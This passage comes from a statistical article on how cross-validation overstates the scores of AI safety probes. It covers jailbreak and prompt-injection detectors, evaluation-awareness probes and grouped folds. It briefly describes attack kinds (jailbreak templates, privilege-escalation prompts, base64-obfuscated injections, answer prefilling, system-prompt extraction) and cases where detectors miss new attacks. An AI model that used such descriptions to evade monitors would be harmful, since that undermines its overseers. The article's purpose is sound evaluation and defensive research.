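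They then simulated datasets with 40 examples and 1,000 features, some with no signal and others with a weak signal in a tenth of the features. The table gives average error rates over 100 simulations, using ten-fold cross-validation. Without a signal, the true error is 0.5.

| Classifier | No signal: lowest | No signal: adjusted | Signal: lowest | Signal: test | Signal: adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
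| Nearest shrunken centroids | 0.384 | 0.511 | 0.106 | 0.136 | 0.152 |
| Support vector machine | 0.475 | 0.498 | 0.142 | 0.138 | 0.157 |
| Decision tree | 0.498 | 0.500 | 0.432 | 0.432 | 0.437 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.432 | 0.552 | 0.233 | 0.276 | 0.307 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.430 | 0.577 | 0.200 | 0.251 | 0.297 |

When the data had no signal, the correction worked well for the first three classifiers, but for nearest neighbours it turned an error that was 7 points too low into one that was 7.7 points too high. With a signal, the adjusted error was too high for all five classifiers. The same was true when Tibshirani and Tibshirani used 400 examples and 100 features, although the original bias was then small. They conclude that selection optimism only matters when there are far more features than examples, as there often are for probes.

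### Why the adjusted error is often too high

Tibshirani and Tibshirani blame the large overcorrections on folds of only four examples, which may make flexible classifiers behave erratically. The equal-candidates model from earlier suggests a further reason. A fold has 1/K of the prompts, so the private luck in one fold is √K times as large as in the whole dataset. If the true selection optimism is t × m, the lowest error in a single fold is too low by √K × t × m on average. The winner's overall error is already too low by t × m, so the expected value of the estimate is

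t × m × (√K − 1).

With four folds, the correction equals the true optimism. With five it is 1.2 times as large, and with ten it is 2.2 times as large. In the earlier example with ten equally good probes, choosing the best inflates the score by 0.73 points, but the correction would subtract about 0.9 points with five folds and 1.6 with ten.

The simulation results for nearest neighbours fit this prediction. When the data had no signal, the estimated optimism was 2.1 times the true value with ten folds, and 1.3 times when Tibshirani and Tibshirani switched to five. But the ratio for nearest shrunken centroids was only 1.1 with ten folds, so the model doesn't explain all the results.

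If one candidate is truly much better, choosing it produces hardly any optimism. Individual folds are noisier, though, so another candidate may still have the lowest error on some of them. The bias estimate can never be negative, so it adds a penalty even when none is needed. It also ignores training-size bias, which had already made the support vector machine's lowest error slightly too high in the datasets with a signal.

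The correction fails completely with leave-one-out cross-validation. Tsamardinos and colleagues note that if a team tries many candidates, at least one will probably be right about each left-out example. The minimum error in every fold is then zero and the formula doubles the error estimate, so an error rate of 70 per cent becomes 140 per cent. They also consider the correction unreliable for AUROC when folds are small, because each fold has too few predictions to calculate AUROC well.

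### McLatchie and Vehtari's correction

McLatchie and Vehtari base their correction on the spread of the candidates' scores instead of the folds. Their scores measure how much probability a model gives to the correct outcomes, so higher is better. They first compute a threshold for judging whether any candidate really beats a baseline. The threshold is the spread of the candidates' differences from the baseline, multiplied by the expected maximum, m. They estimate the spread from the upper half of the differences, as the root mean square distance above the median. If the largest improvement over the baseline is smaller than the threshold, they subtract 1.5 times the threshold from it. Otherwise they leave it unchanged.

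The subtraction was designed for forward search, which adds one predictor at a time, and is applied at every step. It takes seconds or minutes, while repeating the whole search could take many hours.

The method assumes that the differences between equally good models are independent and follow a bell curve centred on zero, at least in the upper half. McLatchie and Vehtari check the shape by fitting a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest differences. If the fit suggests infinite variance, they recommend a slower method such as nested cross-validation. The check needs at least ten candidates. It doesn't test independence, and they acknowledge that correlated predictions can cause errors.

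Little evidence supports the factor of 1.5. Models that look best in cross-validation can be worse than average on new data, because leaving out an influential example changes both the model and how unusual that example appears. A factor of 1 would only cancel the apparent improvement, so the paper uses a larger one, based on a correlation of about −0.8 in a single published example. In one of the paper's simulations, a factor of 2 worked better. For the ten equally good probes, the correction would subtract 1.5 × 1.64 × 0.47, or about 1.2 points, compared with a true optimism of 0.73.

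The threshold also makes the correction drop abruptly to zero. If the candidates are equally good and their spread is known, the best one exceeds the threshold in about 40 per cent of datasets. Its score then gets no correction, even though these are the datasets in which it was luckiest. McLatchie and Vehtari suggest a gradual threshold as future work.

The method is more convincing for deciding when to stop adding predictors. In simulations with 100 predictors, 15 of them useful, it found roughly the point where further predictors stopped helping, though it underestimated the optimism when there were only 100 observations. On four real datasets, the models it chose predicted better than both the models with the highest cross-validated score and those chosen by a two-standard-error rule, which favors simplicity and picked the smallest models every time. The corrected scores were less dependable.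 On sonar data, for example, the method subtracted too much.

### Correcting a candidate that the rule chose

None of these methods comes with a justification for using it to correct the selection optimism of a candidate chosen by the one-standard-error rule. Burman's correction treats each candidate as if the team had fixed it in advance. A team can correct every candidate's score before applying the rule, as Yates and colleagues recommend, but the chosen candidate's corrected score still includes any optimism introduced by the selection.

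Tibshirani and Tibshirani define their correction only for the candidate with the lowest error. If the formula is applied to the rule's choice instead, it counts the gap between that choice and the best candidate as extra optimism. This is wrong because a preference for simplicity should reduce optimism when the candidates are equally good. In the penalty example, the estimated optimism rises from 0.4 to 0.6 points for the medium penalty, which the modified rule chooses, and to 1.4 points for the strong penalty, which the original rule chooses.

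If a team applied the rule separately in each fold, the comparison would no longer imitate the actual choice. With five folds, the standard error within a fold is about √5, or 2.2, times as large as for the whole dataset, so the rule would accept simpler candidates in the folds than it does overall. McLatchie and Vehtari's method has a similar limitation, because it uses how much luck is expected to raise the highest score, and the rule often chooses another candidate.

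A more promising approach, from Tsamardinos and colleagues, is to repeat the selection on resampled predictions. They note that the selection step could consider model complexity, but they tested only selecting the lowest loss.

A kidney transplant study gives an idea of how much optimism can remain. In *Bioinformatics strategies and biomarker refinement using high-throughput transcriptome data in transplantation*, Günther, Sherwood and colleagues (2026) used gene activity in 48 patients to detect rejection of the new kidney, and tuned their classifiers by AUROC with the one-standard-error rule. They also implemented a bias correction for the error rate and adapted it to AUROC, but relied on nested cross-validation for their main results. Across 40 classifiers built from their largest gene set, AUROC averaged 0.947 in the cross-validation used for tuning and 0.928 in nested cross-validation.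 The two figures were the same for random forests, which they didn't tune. For linear discriminant analysis, where they tuned the number of genes, AUROC fell from 0.973 to 0.933.

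## When folds share paraphrases or jailbreak templates

The calculations so far assume that prompts are unrelated, but prompts in safety datasets are often related. Developers paraphrase or translate a small stock of harmful requests, then insert each one into jailbreak templates (reusable wrapper texts, such as a role-play scenario). *Beyond AUROC* (2026) describes a published jailbreak dataset that repeats one underlying request and varies mainly the characters after it. The dataset that replaces it has 850 different requests.

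When related prompts are split between the training and test folds, a classifier can score well by recognising a jailbreak template or source prompt it has already seen. This leakage makes the score too high. Related prompts also carry less information than the same number of independent prompts, so the usual standard error is too small. Grouped folds, which keep related prompts together, prevent the leakage, but the standard error still needs its own correction.

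### How often a test prompt has a relative in training

Suppose a dataset has m versions of each request and a team assigns prompts to K folds at random. A test prompt has no relative in training only if the other m − 1 versions all land in its own fold. Each does so with a probability of about 1/K, so

probability of a relative in training ≈ 1 − (1/K)^(m − 1).

| Versions of each request | 2 folds | 5 folds | 10 folds | Leave-one-out |
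|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| 3 | 75% | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| 5 | 94% | 99.8% | 99.99% | 100% |

Using more folds reduces training-size bias but increases leakage. Leave-one-out, the best choice for unrelated prompts, is the worst one here.

The effect on the score depends on how much training on a related prompt helps. For example, a candidate might get 98 per cent of prompts right when it has trained on a related prompt and 85 per cent otherwise. With pairs of paraphrases and five folds, its cross-validated accuracy is 0.8 × 98 + 0.2 × 85, or 95.4 per cent. With sets of five paraphrases, it is 98.0 per cent. If real users write new requests, its expected accuracy is 85 per cent.

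A related training example helps a probe classify a test prompt only if the two have the same label. Paraphrases of a harmful request do, but a shared template predicts the label only if it contains harmful requests more often than benign ones. Wu and Wei prevented this by writing a harmless twin for each harmful request and putting both in the same template. They also kept twins together when they split the data. Separating them would have made the score too low, because a probe that had memorised the harmful version would tend to flag its nearly identical twin. The same template can still appear in training and test, so their scores apply to new requests in familiar templates. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) uses a similar design for AI agents, with test cases that differ only in the text where an attacker would insert instructions.

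Leakage between folds can give a probe a near-perfect score even when there is no useful signal. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) includes a control test with two models fine-tuned on random portions of data, where a probe should have found no such signal. Its cross-validated AUROC was still close to 1.0, because identical or nearly identical activations could fall in both training and test folds. Keeping these duplicates in the same fold removed the leak.

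### What leakage does to the rule's choice

The one-standard-error rule depends only on differences between scores, so if leakage adds five points to every candidate's score, the rule makes the same choice and the reported score is five points too high.

But leakage usually helps some candidates more than others, since a flexible probe can memorise wrappers better than a heavily penalised one. Suppose two probes have these (invented) accuracies:

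| Probe | Random folds | Folds grouped by template |
|---|---|---|
| Strong penalty | 91% | 86% |
| Weak penalty | 95% | 84% |

If the standard error is one point, the weak-penalty probe's four-point lead on random folds is larger than either rule's band, so both rules select it, although it does worse on new templates and its score is 11 points too high. With grouped folds, both rules select the strong-penalty probe. The band can't prevent the mistake on random folds because it only allows for chance differences, and leakage favours the more flexible weak-penalty probe every time.

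*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) tests probes against attackers who write the opening words of the model's answer. For one Qwen model, choosing the layer again moved the probe from layer 4 to layer 19 and improved detection on material like the training data. However, of four new templates that led to harmful answers, the layer-19 probe detected none and the layer-4 probe detected one. Four templates are too few to show which layer is better, but the result shows why a team should check its choice on new templates.

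### How many unrelated prompts the data are worth

Suppose a team has 1,000 prompts, made by inserting 20 requests into each of 50 templates. A probe that recognises a template as an attack will probably get most of that template's 20 prompts right, and a probe that doesn't may miss most of them. Each result is 1 if the probe is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let v be the variance of one result, and let w be the correlation between the probe's results on two prompts with the same template.

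1. If the m results for a template were unrelated, their total would have a variance of m × v.
2. Each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of results adds a covariance of w × v.
3. The variance of the total is therefore m × v × [1 + (m − 1)w].

Survey statisticians call the factor in brackets the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)w.

With 20 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 6.7. The 1,000 prompts then carry as much information about accuracy as about 149 unrelated prompts (1,000/6.7). An accuracy of 90 per cent has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points instead of 0.95.

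| How the 1,000 prompts are related | Correlation within groups | Design effect | Effective number of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 pairs | 0.5 | 1.5 | 667 |
| 200 sets of 5 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 333 |
| 50 templates with 20 prompts each | 0.05 | 1.95 | 513 |
| 50 templates with 20 prompts each | 0.3 | 6.7 | 149 |
| 10 templates with 100 prompts each | 0.3 | 30.7 | 33 |

Adding more requests to the same templates soon stops helping. At a correlation of 0.3, 50 templates can't provide more information than 167 unrelated prompts (50/0.3), however many requests the team inserts into them. Unequal group sizes reduce the effective number of prompts further. To account for this, the team replaces m with the sum of the squared group sizes divided by the total number of prompts. If one popular template accounts for 500 of the 1,000 prompts and 25 others have 20 each, the full set is equivalent to only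 about 13 unrelated prompts at the same correlation.

### A band that is too narrow

In the example with 149 effective prompts, a team that ignores the templates will calculate a band 39 per cent (1/√6.7) as wide as it should be. With two equally good candidates, the share of selection optimism that remains is e^(−c²/4), where c is 1 for a correct modified band. Here c is 0.39, so the modified rule removes about 4 per cent of the optimism instead of 22 per cent. If the candidates' scores have a correlation of 0.75, the original rule removes 14 per cent instead of 63 per cent.

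The next table gives the optimism in percentage points, assuming that the difference between the candidates has the same design effect as their scores.

| How the team chooses | Expected if the prompts were unrelated | Actual, with the too-narrow band | Actual, with the correct band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 0.27 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Modified rule | 0.21 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Original rule | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.25 |

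Correcting the band restores the proportion of optimism that each rule removes. The remaining optimism is still about 2.6 times what it would be with 1,000 unrelated prompts, because the scores are noisier.

The assumption about the design effect may not hold. If two probes miss the same templates, the prompts on which they disagree could be spread fairly evenly across templates, which would make the design effect for the difference smaller. A team should calculate the uncertainty of the difference from its own results.

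### Standard errors and bootstraps that respect groups

To compare two candidates, give each prompt a 1 if only the best-scoring candidate is right, −1 if only the other is right, and 0 otherwise. The average of these values is the difference in accuracy, D. For each group g, add up the values and subtract D times the number of prompts in the group. If the result is e_g, and there are G groups and n prompts, then

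grouped SE of the difference = (1/n) × √[ G/(G − 1) × (e₁² + … + e_G²) ].

Suppose five templates have ten prompts each. Only the best-scoring candidate is right on nine prompts, and only the other candidate is right on four, so D is 5/50, or 10 points. Treating the prompts as unrelated gives a standard error of 7.1 points. If the best-scoring candidate's wins minus losses on the five templates are 4, 0, 3, −1 and −1, the values of e_g are 3, −1, 2, −2 and −2, and the grouped standard error is 10.5 points. With a band of one standard error of the difference, the rule keeps the best-scoring candidate under the first estimate but accepts the other under the second if it is simpler.

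For AUROC, F1 or a detection rate, the team can use a cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups instead of single prompts. Each draw takes as many groups as the dataset contains, with replacement. The team needs to score all candidates on the same draws to preserve the correlations between their scores. To compare jailbreak attacks and defences, Hong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, draw 100 prompt identifiers with replacement, apply the same draw to every combination of model, attack and defence, and repeat this 10,000 times. Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *Gate AI*, instead resample individual prompts within each source and label, so their confidence intervals may be too narrow if some of those prompts are related.

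The standard error calculated from random fold scores similarly misses most of the variation between templates, because each fold receives much the same mix of them. Grouped folds capture this variation, but five fold scores give only a rough estimate of it. None of these methods can make up for having very few groups. With the five templates above, one unusual template could change the grouped standard error considerably.

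### Leaving out whole datasets

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Max Fomin measured how much linear probes' scores fall on data from an unfamiliar source. Fomin trained the probes on 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, including harmful requests, jailbreaks, benign text and prompt injections (instructions that an attacker plants to redirect a model). Fomin merged two closely related datasets and held out each of the resulting 17 in turn.

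For Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC was 0.996 in five-fold cross-validation and 0.997 on official test sets from six of the datasets. With leave-one-dataset-out, it was 0.912. The official test sets were separate from the training data but came from the same sources, so scoring them gave no warning of the drop. Other models had gaps of similar size or larger:

| Model | Five-fold AUROC | Leave-one-dataset-out AUROC | Gap (points) |
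|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

Cross-validation ranked the models wrongly and gave scores that were too high. Both Qwen models scored slightly above Llama on the random folds but far below it on new datasets. A team that chose the smallest model with a near-perfect score would have picked the one that transferred worst.

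One likely reason is that 11 of the 17 datasets contain only one class, six malicious and five benign. Recognising one of these datasets is enough to predict the label, and a classifier trained to identify the dataset from the same Llama activations was right 89.1 per cent of the time. Mosscap is one of these datasets, and every prompt in it starts with the same instruction to protect a secret password. The probe classified 99.5 per cent of Mosscap's official test prompts correctly, but only 79.4 per cent when Fomin left Mosscap out of training. On Enron's business emails, which are all benign, the false-positive rate rose from 0.8 to 17.4 per cent.

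Single-class datasets don't fully explain the accuracy gap, which still averaged 12.5 points in five datasets with a more even mix of classes. A left-out dataset can also contain new kinds of attack or use a different boundary between malicious and benign. Leaving it out also removes training data, so part of the gap is training-size bias. When Fomin disabled 14 features that looked like shortcuts for identifying the dataset, AUROC barely changed. Seven attempts to make the probes generalise better changed accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 points.

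The leave-one-dataset-out figures pool scores from 17 separately trained probes, whose scales may differ, which could lower AUROC. For the models other than Llama-3.1-8B, Fomin also chose the layer and token position by leave-one-dataset-out accuracy, which biases those figures somewhat upward.

Duplicates probably make the gap look smaller than it is. Fomin found that 10.5 per cent of prompts, all of them benign, had exact copies in another dataset. When one dataset is left out, copies of its prompts remain in the training data and make the test easier. Fomin checked only for overlap between datasets, so the audit doesn't show how much of the gap comes from paraphrases or templates repeated within each dataset.

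Fomin also left out whole categories, such as all harmful requests or all indirect prompt injections. Accuracy fell by another 2.6 points overall. For harmful requests it fell from 71.1 to 44.6 per cent, because the two datasets in that category, AdvBench and HarmBench, are very similar. When only one was left out, the probe could still learn from the other. For jailbreaks and indirect injections, the additional drop was about one point or less.

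### Losses on new attack types and sources

A controlled experiment helps separate the effect of repeated wording from that of missing attack types. Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, generated 5,441 prompts from a small stock of task templates, documents and inserted instructions. A classifier fine-tuned on part of this data was 100 per cent accurate on a random tenth of the training pool held out for testing. More than 70 per cent of those test prompts had the same first 50 characters as a training prompt.

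Accuracy fell to 75.5 per cent on a separate test set, where the documents and instructions were all new and three attack types were missing from training. The classifier caught every attack of two familiar types despite the new wording, but only 18.2 per cent of obfuscated attacks, a missing type that includes instructions written in base64. Adding 24 examples of two missing types to the training data raised performance on a related subset from 66.7 to 96.5 per cent. Most of the loss therefore came from unfamiliar attack types, and a team that grouped this dataset by document or by wording alone would not have found it.

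*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compares a random split of nine jailbreak sources with a split that kept five sources for testing. On the random split, the best classifier based on word frequencies came within one point of a fine-tuned language model. On the five new sources, every such classifier had an F1 score below 0.43. Jailbreaks made up 97 per cent of that test set, so flagging every prompt would have scored about 0.98. Several of the training sources are collections of jailbreak prompts, whereas the new sources include AdvBench and HarmBench, which are largely plain harmful requests, so the second split changed the task as well as the wording.

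### Tests on new groups with little loss

In one study, holding out whole groups barely changed the score. Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, fine-tuned a small language model that reached an AUROC of 0.997 on random splits. When they held out one of five jailbreak types at a time, AUROC stayed between 0.99 and 1.00.

This was a fairly mild test because similar types of attack remained in the training data. Three of the five types are variants of "privilege escalation", in which the prompt tells the target model that it has special powers or permissions. The detector caught every attack of two of these types and 96 per cent of the third. The most distinctive type, in which the prompt argues that breaking the rules is ethical, had the highest miss rate, at 8 per cent, compared with 1.7 per cent for all jailbreaks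 on random splits. Hawkins and colleagues also used classifiers to assign many prompts to types, so some prompts of the held-out type may have remained in the training data under another label.

In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), the task was to detect errors in a model's reasoning. Keeping all variants of a problem in one fold changed AUROC by at most 0.003 in each of five models and raised it slightly in three. If each problem appears both with and without errors, recognising the problem doesn't reveal the label. Wu and Wei's twins also remove this clue to the label.

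Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, describe a system that looks for users trying to extract an application's hidden instructions. They report a mean recall of 99.98 per cent on attack families left out of training, with no false alarms. The system checks single queries and also analyses how similar a user's successive queries are, a pattern that may change little when the wording of the attack changes.

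These results are compatible with Fomin's. Grouping has little effect if group membership doesn't reveal the label, if similar groups remain in training, or if the classifier relies on features that the groups share. A small drop in score under one kind of grouping doesn't imply a small drop under another. Jiao and Anderson had already grouped their trajectories by scenario and request, and their score still fell by 18 points when they left out whole benchmarks.

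### Choosing what counts as a group

In the ecological review that recommends the modified rule, Yates and colleagues state that a cross-validated score is valid only if, after accounting for the model, the test data are independent of the training data or at least interchangeable with them. They recommend leaving out whole groups to measure how well a model predicts for new groups, and spreading each group evenly across the folds for predictions about existing groups.

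Both aims can be legitimate for a safety team. If users keep copying the same 50 templates from the internet, a score on familiar templates describes part of the real traffic. But the team shouldn't present that score as evidence about new attacks. The choice of group determines what the score means:

| Kept together in one fold | Performance the score estimates |
|---|---|
| All versions of a request, including paraphrases and translations | New requests in familiar templates |
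| All prompts with the same template | New templates of familiar kinds |
| All attacks of one method, such as encoding | New methods of attack |
| All prompts from one dataset | New sources, with their own style and labelling |

The best way to group examples depends on what repeats in the data. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) groups prompts by intent. *DriftNet* (2026) groups its records of AI agents by task template, because templates repeat most in them. Grouping by attack method is harder because one attack can fit several methods. Hong and colleagues often give an attack more than one method label, so a team has to decide which label defines the group.

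Benign prompts need groups too, because otherwise the false-positive rate is measured on prompts similar to those in the training folds. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) leaves out one attack family at a time, together with the benign sessions from the same host computers.

Prompt sets often reuse both requests and templates. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* combines 40 requests with 15 templates to make 600 harmful training prompts. If all prompts that share a request or a template had to stay in the same group, all 600 would end up in one group, leaving nothing to test on. A team could instead test on the 24 prompts that combine eight requests with three templates, and train on the 384 that combine the other 32 requests with the other 12 templates. That round would leave out the remaining 192 prompts, but its score would measure performance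 on prompts whose request and template are both new.

### Why removing exact duplicates isn't enough

Majhi and colleagues removed duplicates and compared MD5 hashes to confirm that no text appeared in both the training and test sets of their random split. An MD5 hash is a short code calculated from a text. Changing one character changes the hash, so this check detects exact copies but not two prompts that put different requests into the same template.

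Goehausen and Sousa used a looser comparison. They broke each prompt into overlapping five-character strings and linked two prompts if they shared at least about 80 per cent of their combined distinct strings. For two requests of equal length in the same template, the share is roughly T/(T + 2R), where T is the template's length and R is each request's length. The share therefore reaches 80 per cent only if the template is at least eight times as long as each request. Two 100-character requests in a 600-character template reach only 75 per cent, so the check would normally fail to link them.

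Goehausen and Sousa acknowledge that heavy paraphrasing, translation and encoding can also escape the check, and plan to add comparisons based on meaning. Their main results come from random folds, with grouped folds as a separate check for leakage. They also compare the classifier's existing predictions with shuffled labels, but this can't reveal leakage between folds, because fixed predictions will match shuffled labels only by chance whether or not there was a leak. To find a leak, they would have to shuffle the labels before training, give all copies of a prompt the same shuffled label, and rerun the whole cross-validation. A score clearly better than chance would then point to a leak.

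Recording each prompt's origin when creating the dataset is safer than inferring it later from the text. *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (2026) uses a probe to distinguish prose and poetry versions of the same prompts, and it keeps both versions of each prompt in one fold using a shared identifier. A text comparison could easily miss the connection, since a poem and its prose original may have few words in common. If a dataset lacks such identifiers, a team can search for shared openings, compare the meanings of prompts, and read a sample of the closest matches across folds. It should also check for duplicate activations, because activations are the probe's input.

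## Procedures that separate choosing from reporting

With grouped folds, a cross-validated score estimates performance on the right kind of prompt, but the score is still inflated if the team also uses it to choose a probe. The one-standard-error rule is therefore only for choosing, and estimating how well the chosen probe performs requires prompts that had no influence on the choice.

### A locked test set

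The simplest procedure sets some data aside at the start.

1. Sort the prompts into groups and put some whole groups in a locked test set.
2. Run the entire search on the rest. Cross-validate every candidate in grouped folds, apply the one-standard-error rule, and set the threshold.
3. Train the chosen candidate on all the data outside the test set and freeze it.
4. Score it once on the test set and report that score, whatever it is.

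This requires no training beyond the search. The score estimates how well one particular probe, with its weights and threshold fixed, will perform on new prompts of the same kinds.

A separate test set needs many prompts. At 90 per cent accuracy, a margin of error of ±1 point takes about 3,500 unrelated prompts, and more if they are related. A small test set can give a less accurate score than cross-validation. Suppose a team has 1,200 unrelated prompts and ten equally good probes, as in the earlier example. If it holds out 200 prompts for testing, the test score is right on average but has a standard error of 2.1 points. The cross-validated score of the probe chosen by the modified rule, from the other 1,000 prompts, is too high by 0.57 points on average but is typically only about 1 point from the truth. With a test set, however, the team doesn't have to estimate this inflation, which could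 be much larger than 0.57 points if information leaked between folds.

### Studies that tested on separate data

McKenzie and colleagues used different data for each decision. They chose the layer by five-fold accuracy on synthetic prompts, and the type of pooling by AUROC on the development portions of four outside datasets, where the best type averaged more than 0.95. They reported AUROC on the test portions of those four datasets and on two more datasets not used in development. GPT-4o wrote several synthetic prompts for each situation, so related prompts could have ended up in different folds if the folds were not split by situation. That might have affected the choice of layer, but not the reported score.

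On four of the six datasets, the probes performed roughly in line with the baseline language models. On one of the two untouched datasets, they beat every baseline except those built on the largest model, but on the other they did worse than nearly all the baselines.

Wiryadi (2026), in *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, trained probes to tell Python functions with a security flaw from their corrected versions. Wiryadi compared layers, four pooling methods and three penalties, and chose the combination with the highest AUROC over five folds. Each software project was kept within one fold, so a function and its correction were always in the same fold. Wiryadi then scored the chosen probes on 152 functions from other projects.

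| Model | AUROC used to choose | AUROC on other projects |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 0.841 | 0.846 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 0.838 | 0.821 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 0.831 | 0.844 |
| Devstral-Small | 0.846 | 0.771 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.846 | 0.787 |

The average fell from 0.840 to 0.814. The two models that tied for the highest score in the search had the lowest scores afterwards, as would be expected if luck had helped them. But each figure in the last column has a standard error of roughly 0.036, so the drop could also be due to which projects were in the test data.

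The main result comes from a third source, 147 real vulnerabilities of types absent from training. The probes scored the flawed function higher than its correction in 61 to 67 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Wiryadi also asked the same models directly, using whichever prompt did best on the test cases. Choosing the prompt this way inflated the score for direct asking, which makes the probes' lead more convincing.

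### One dataset for choosing and reporting

In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to distinguish test prompts from real use. They used six training sets at each of 80 layers, which gave 480 candidate probes. For each training set, they kept the layer with the highest AUROC on one benchmark dataset. They then reported those same six maxima, which range from 0.642 to 0.829.

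Nguyen and colleagues also used the benchmark to set the classification threshold and to train some of the probes, including the one that scored 0.829. Those probes could therefore have been tested on prompts related or identical to ones in their training data, so the team calculated results with and without the benchmark. They also checked all six probes on other datasets. They then used these checks to choose a probe with an AUROC of 0.816, so the checks became part of the selection too.

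Random probes on the same layer had an AUROC of 0.517. This control is too easy to beat, because it compares a probe chosen as the best of 80 layers with random probes on only one. A matching control would take the best random probe across all 80 layers. Four of the six winning probes were on layers 23 or 24, which suggests that the choice of layer wasn't only luck, but 0.816 is still the score used to choose the layer.

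### Why repeated looks wear out a test set

A test set stays locked only while its results don't affect later decisions. If a team scores ten probes on it and reports the best, the selection optimism is the same as on any validation set of that size, 0.73 points in the earlier example. Adjusting a probe after each test result can inflate the score more, because the adjustments accumulate.

Choosing classifiers by their test scores can quickly inflate the reported score. Suppose, as an extreme case, that a team submits 101 classifiers that answer at random on a test set of 1,000 prompts, and sees only their scores, not the labels. It reverses the answers of every classifier that scored below 50 per cent, then takes a majority vote of all 101. After the reversals, the classifiers agree with the test labels 51.3 per cent of the time on average, and voting combines their small advantages. The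 vote's test accuracy is about Φ(0.8 × √(101/1,000)), or 60 per cent, although it would be right only half the time on new prompts. Reporting the best single classifier would have given about 54 per cent. A team that keeps whichever changes improve its test score inflates that score in the same way, but more slowly.

Kramár and colleagues chose the random starting point and threshold for each of their Gemini probes by its loss on validation data, and reported its loss on test data. For ten versions of the probes, choosing the starting point by test loss instead would have lowered the reported loss by 0.014 on average, and in one case from 0.045 to 0.022. Some of that improvement might have been real, because the test data contained long prompts and jailbreaks that the validation data lacked.

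They chose the architecture later, after seeing the test results. The probe they call "selected" had a test error of 2.64 per cent, and two others had 2.50 and 2.53. They passed over the best one because its error bars were much wider. The test set therefore informed the choice, but this probably inflated the reported performance only slightly, because they didn't simply take the lowest error. They also used the test data to sweep the thresholds for combining the probe with a language model, and considered this harmless because only one parameter varied. That is plausible, because neighbouring thresholds produce nearly the same errors.

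Kramár and colleagues also ran AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. It tried about 2,500 architectures and scored them by validation error. The researchers believe a large early improvement came from "climbing randomness", and the resulting probes improved less on the test data than they had during the search.

No prompt appeared in more than one of their splits. Their filter for long attack prompts also removed 1,711 of 2,147 because they matched attacks in the training data. The test prompts are still related to one another. The 17,108 jailbreak prompts are versions of at most 1,401 attacks, so they carry less information than 17,108 unrelated prompts would.

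### A safety study that used the rule

In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) used a form of the original one-standard-error rule and then measured the result on other data. They changed language models' activations to raise or lower the rate of harmful tool calls. They had to choose a layer and a strength for the change, and picked the smallest strength whose improvement was within one bootstrap standard error of the best. The rule fits well here because strengths have a natural order. This appears to be the use of the rule closest to choosing a safety probe, although they selected an intervention rather than a classifier and made no allowance for correlation.

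Bonás and colleagues split their scenarios into 35 for training, 16 for choosing the layer, 17 for choosing the strength and 40 for the final results. They kept related requests and all their translations in the same split. For each of three models, they chose the layer whose probe had the highest balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on the two classes. The winning scores were 97, 85 and 74 per cent. They warn that the confidence intervals around these scores don't account for the choice among layers and aren't "independent confirmation" of it. The 97 per cent is especially weak evidence, because only two of that model's 2,560 validation responses were unsafe.

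The final results are changes in the rate of harmful calls, not probe scores. Bonás and colleagues say the last evaluation is not an independent replication because they had already inspected outcomes on the 40 final scenarios in earlier work.

### Nested cross-validation

A team with too little data for a test set can give every prompt a turn in one.

1. Divide the groups into outer folds, say five.
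2. Set one outer fold aside and divide the remaining groups into inner folds.
3. Run the entire search on the inner folds. Select any features, cross-validate every candidate, calculate the band, apply the one-standard-error rule and set the threshold.
4. Train the chosen candidate on everything outside the outer fold, and score it on that fold.
5. Do the same for the other outer folds, and combine the scores into the one to report.
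6. Run the search once more on all the data to produce the classifier for use.

Nested cross-validation with K outer folds, J inner folds and M candidates takes (K + 1) × (J × M + 1) rounds of training. For Jiao and Anderson's 648 probes, with their four folds as inner folds and five outer folds added, the total would be 15,558 rounds, six times as many as for a single search. That is practical for linear probes on stored activations, but rarely for fine-tuned guard models.

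The outer rounds may choose different candidates. If they pick layers 12, 12, 14, 20 and 12, the reported score averages five probes, none of which the team will deploy. The deployed probe comes from a sixth search that uses all the data, leaving none to test it. Nested cross-validation therefore estimates how well the selection procedure tends to work, and the deployed probe may be better or worse than that average. The estimate also tends to be slightly pessimistic because each outer round trains on less data than the final search. The team should list what each round chose. If the choices and their scores are similar, the average is a fair guide to the deployed probe.

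Fox and Monette give an example in which the choices are not similar. They generated 1,000 observations and 100 predictors with no relation to the outcome, and a stepwise procedure kept 15 of the predictors. Cross-validating only the selected model gave a squared error of 0.96, below the lowest possible value of 1. Cross-validating the whole procedure gave 1.07. Because the data are artificial, the selected model's true error can be calculated from its published coefficients. It is 1 plus the sum of their squares plus the squared error in the constant, or 1.054. The whole-procedure estimate was close to this, even though the procedure selected 40 different predictors across the ten rounds and only three of them in every round.

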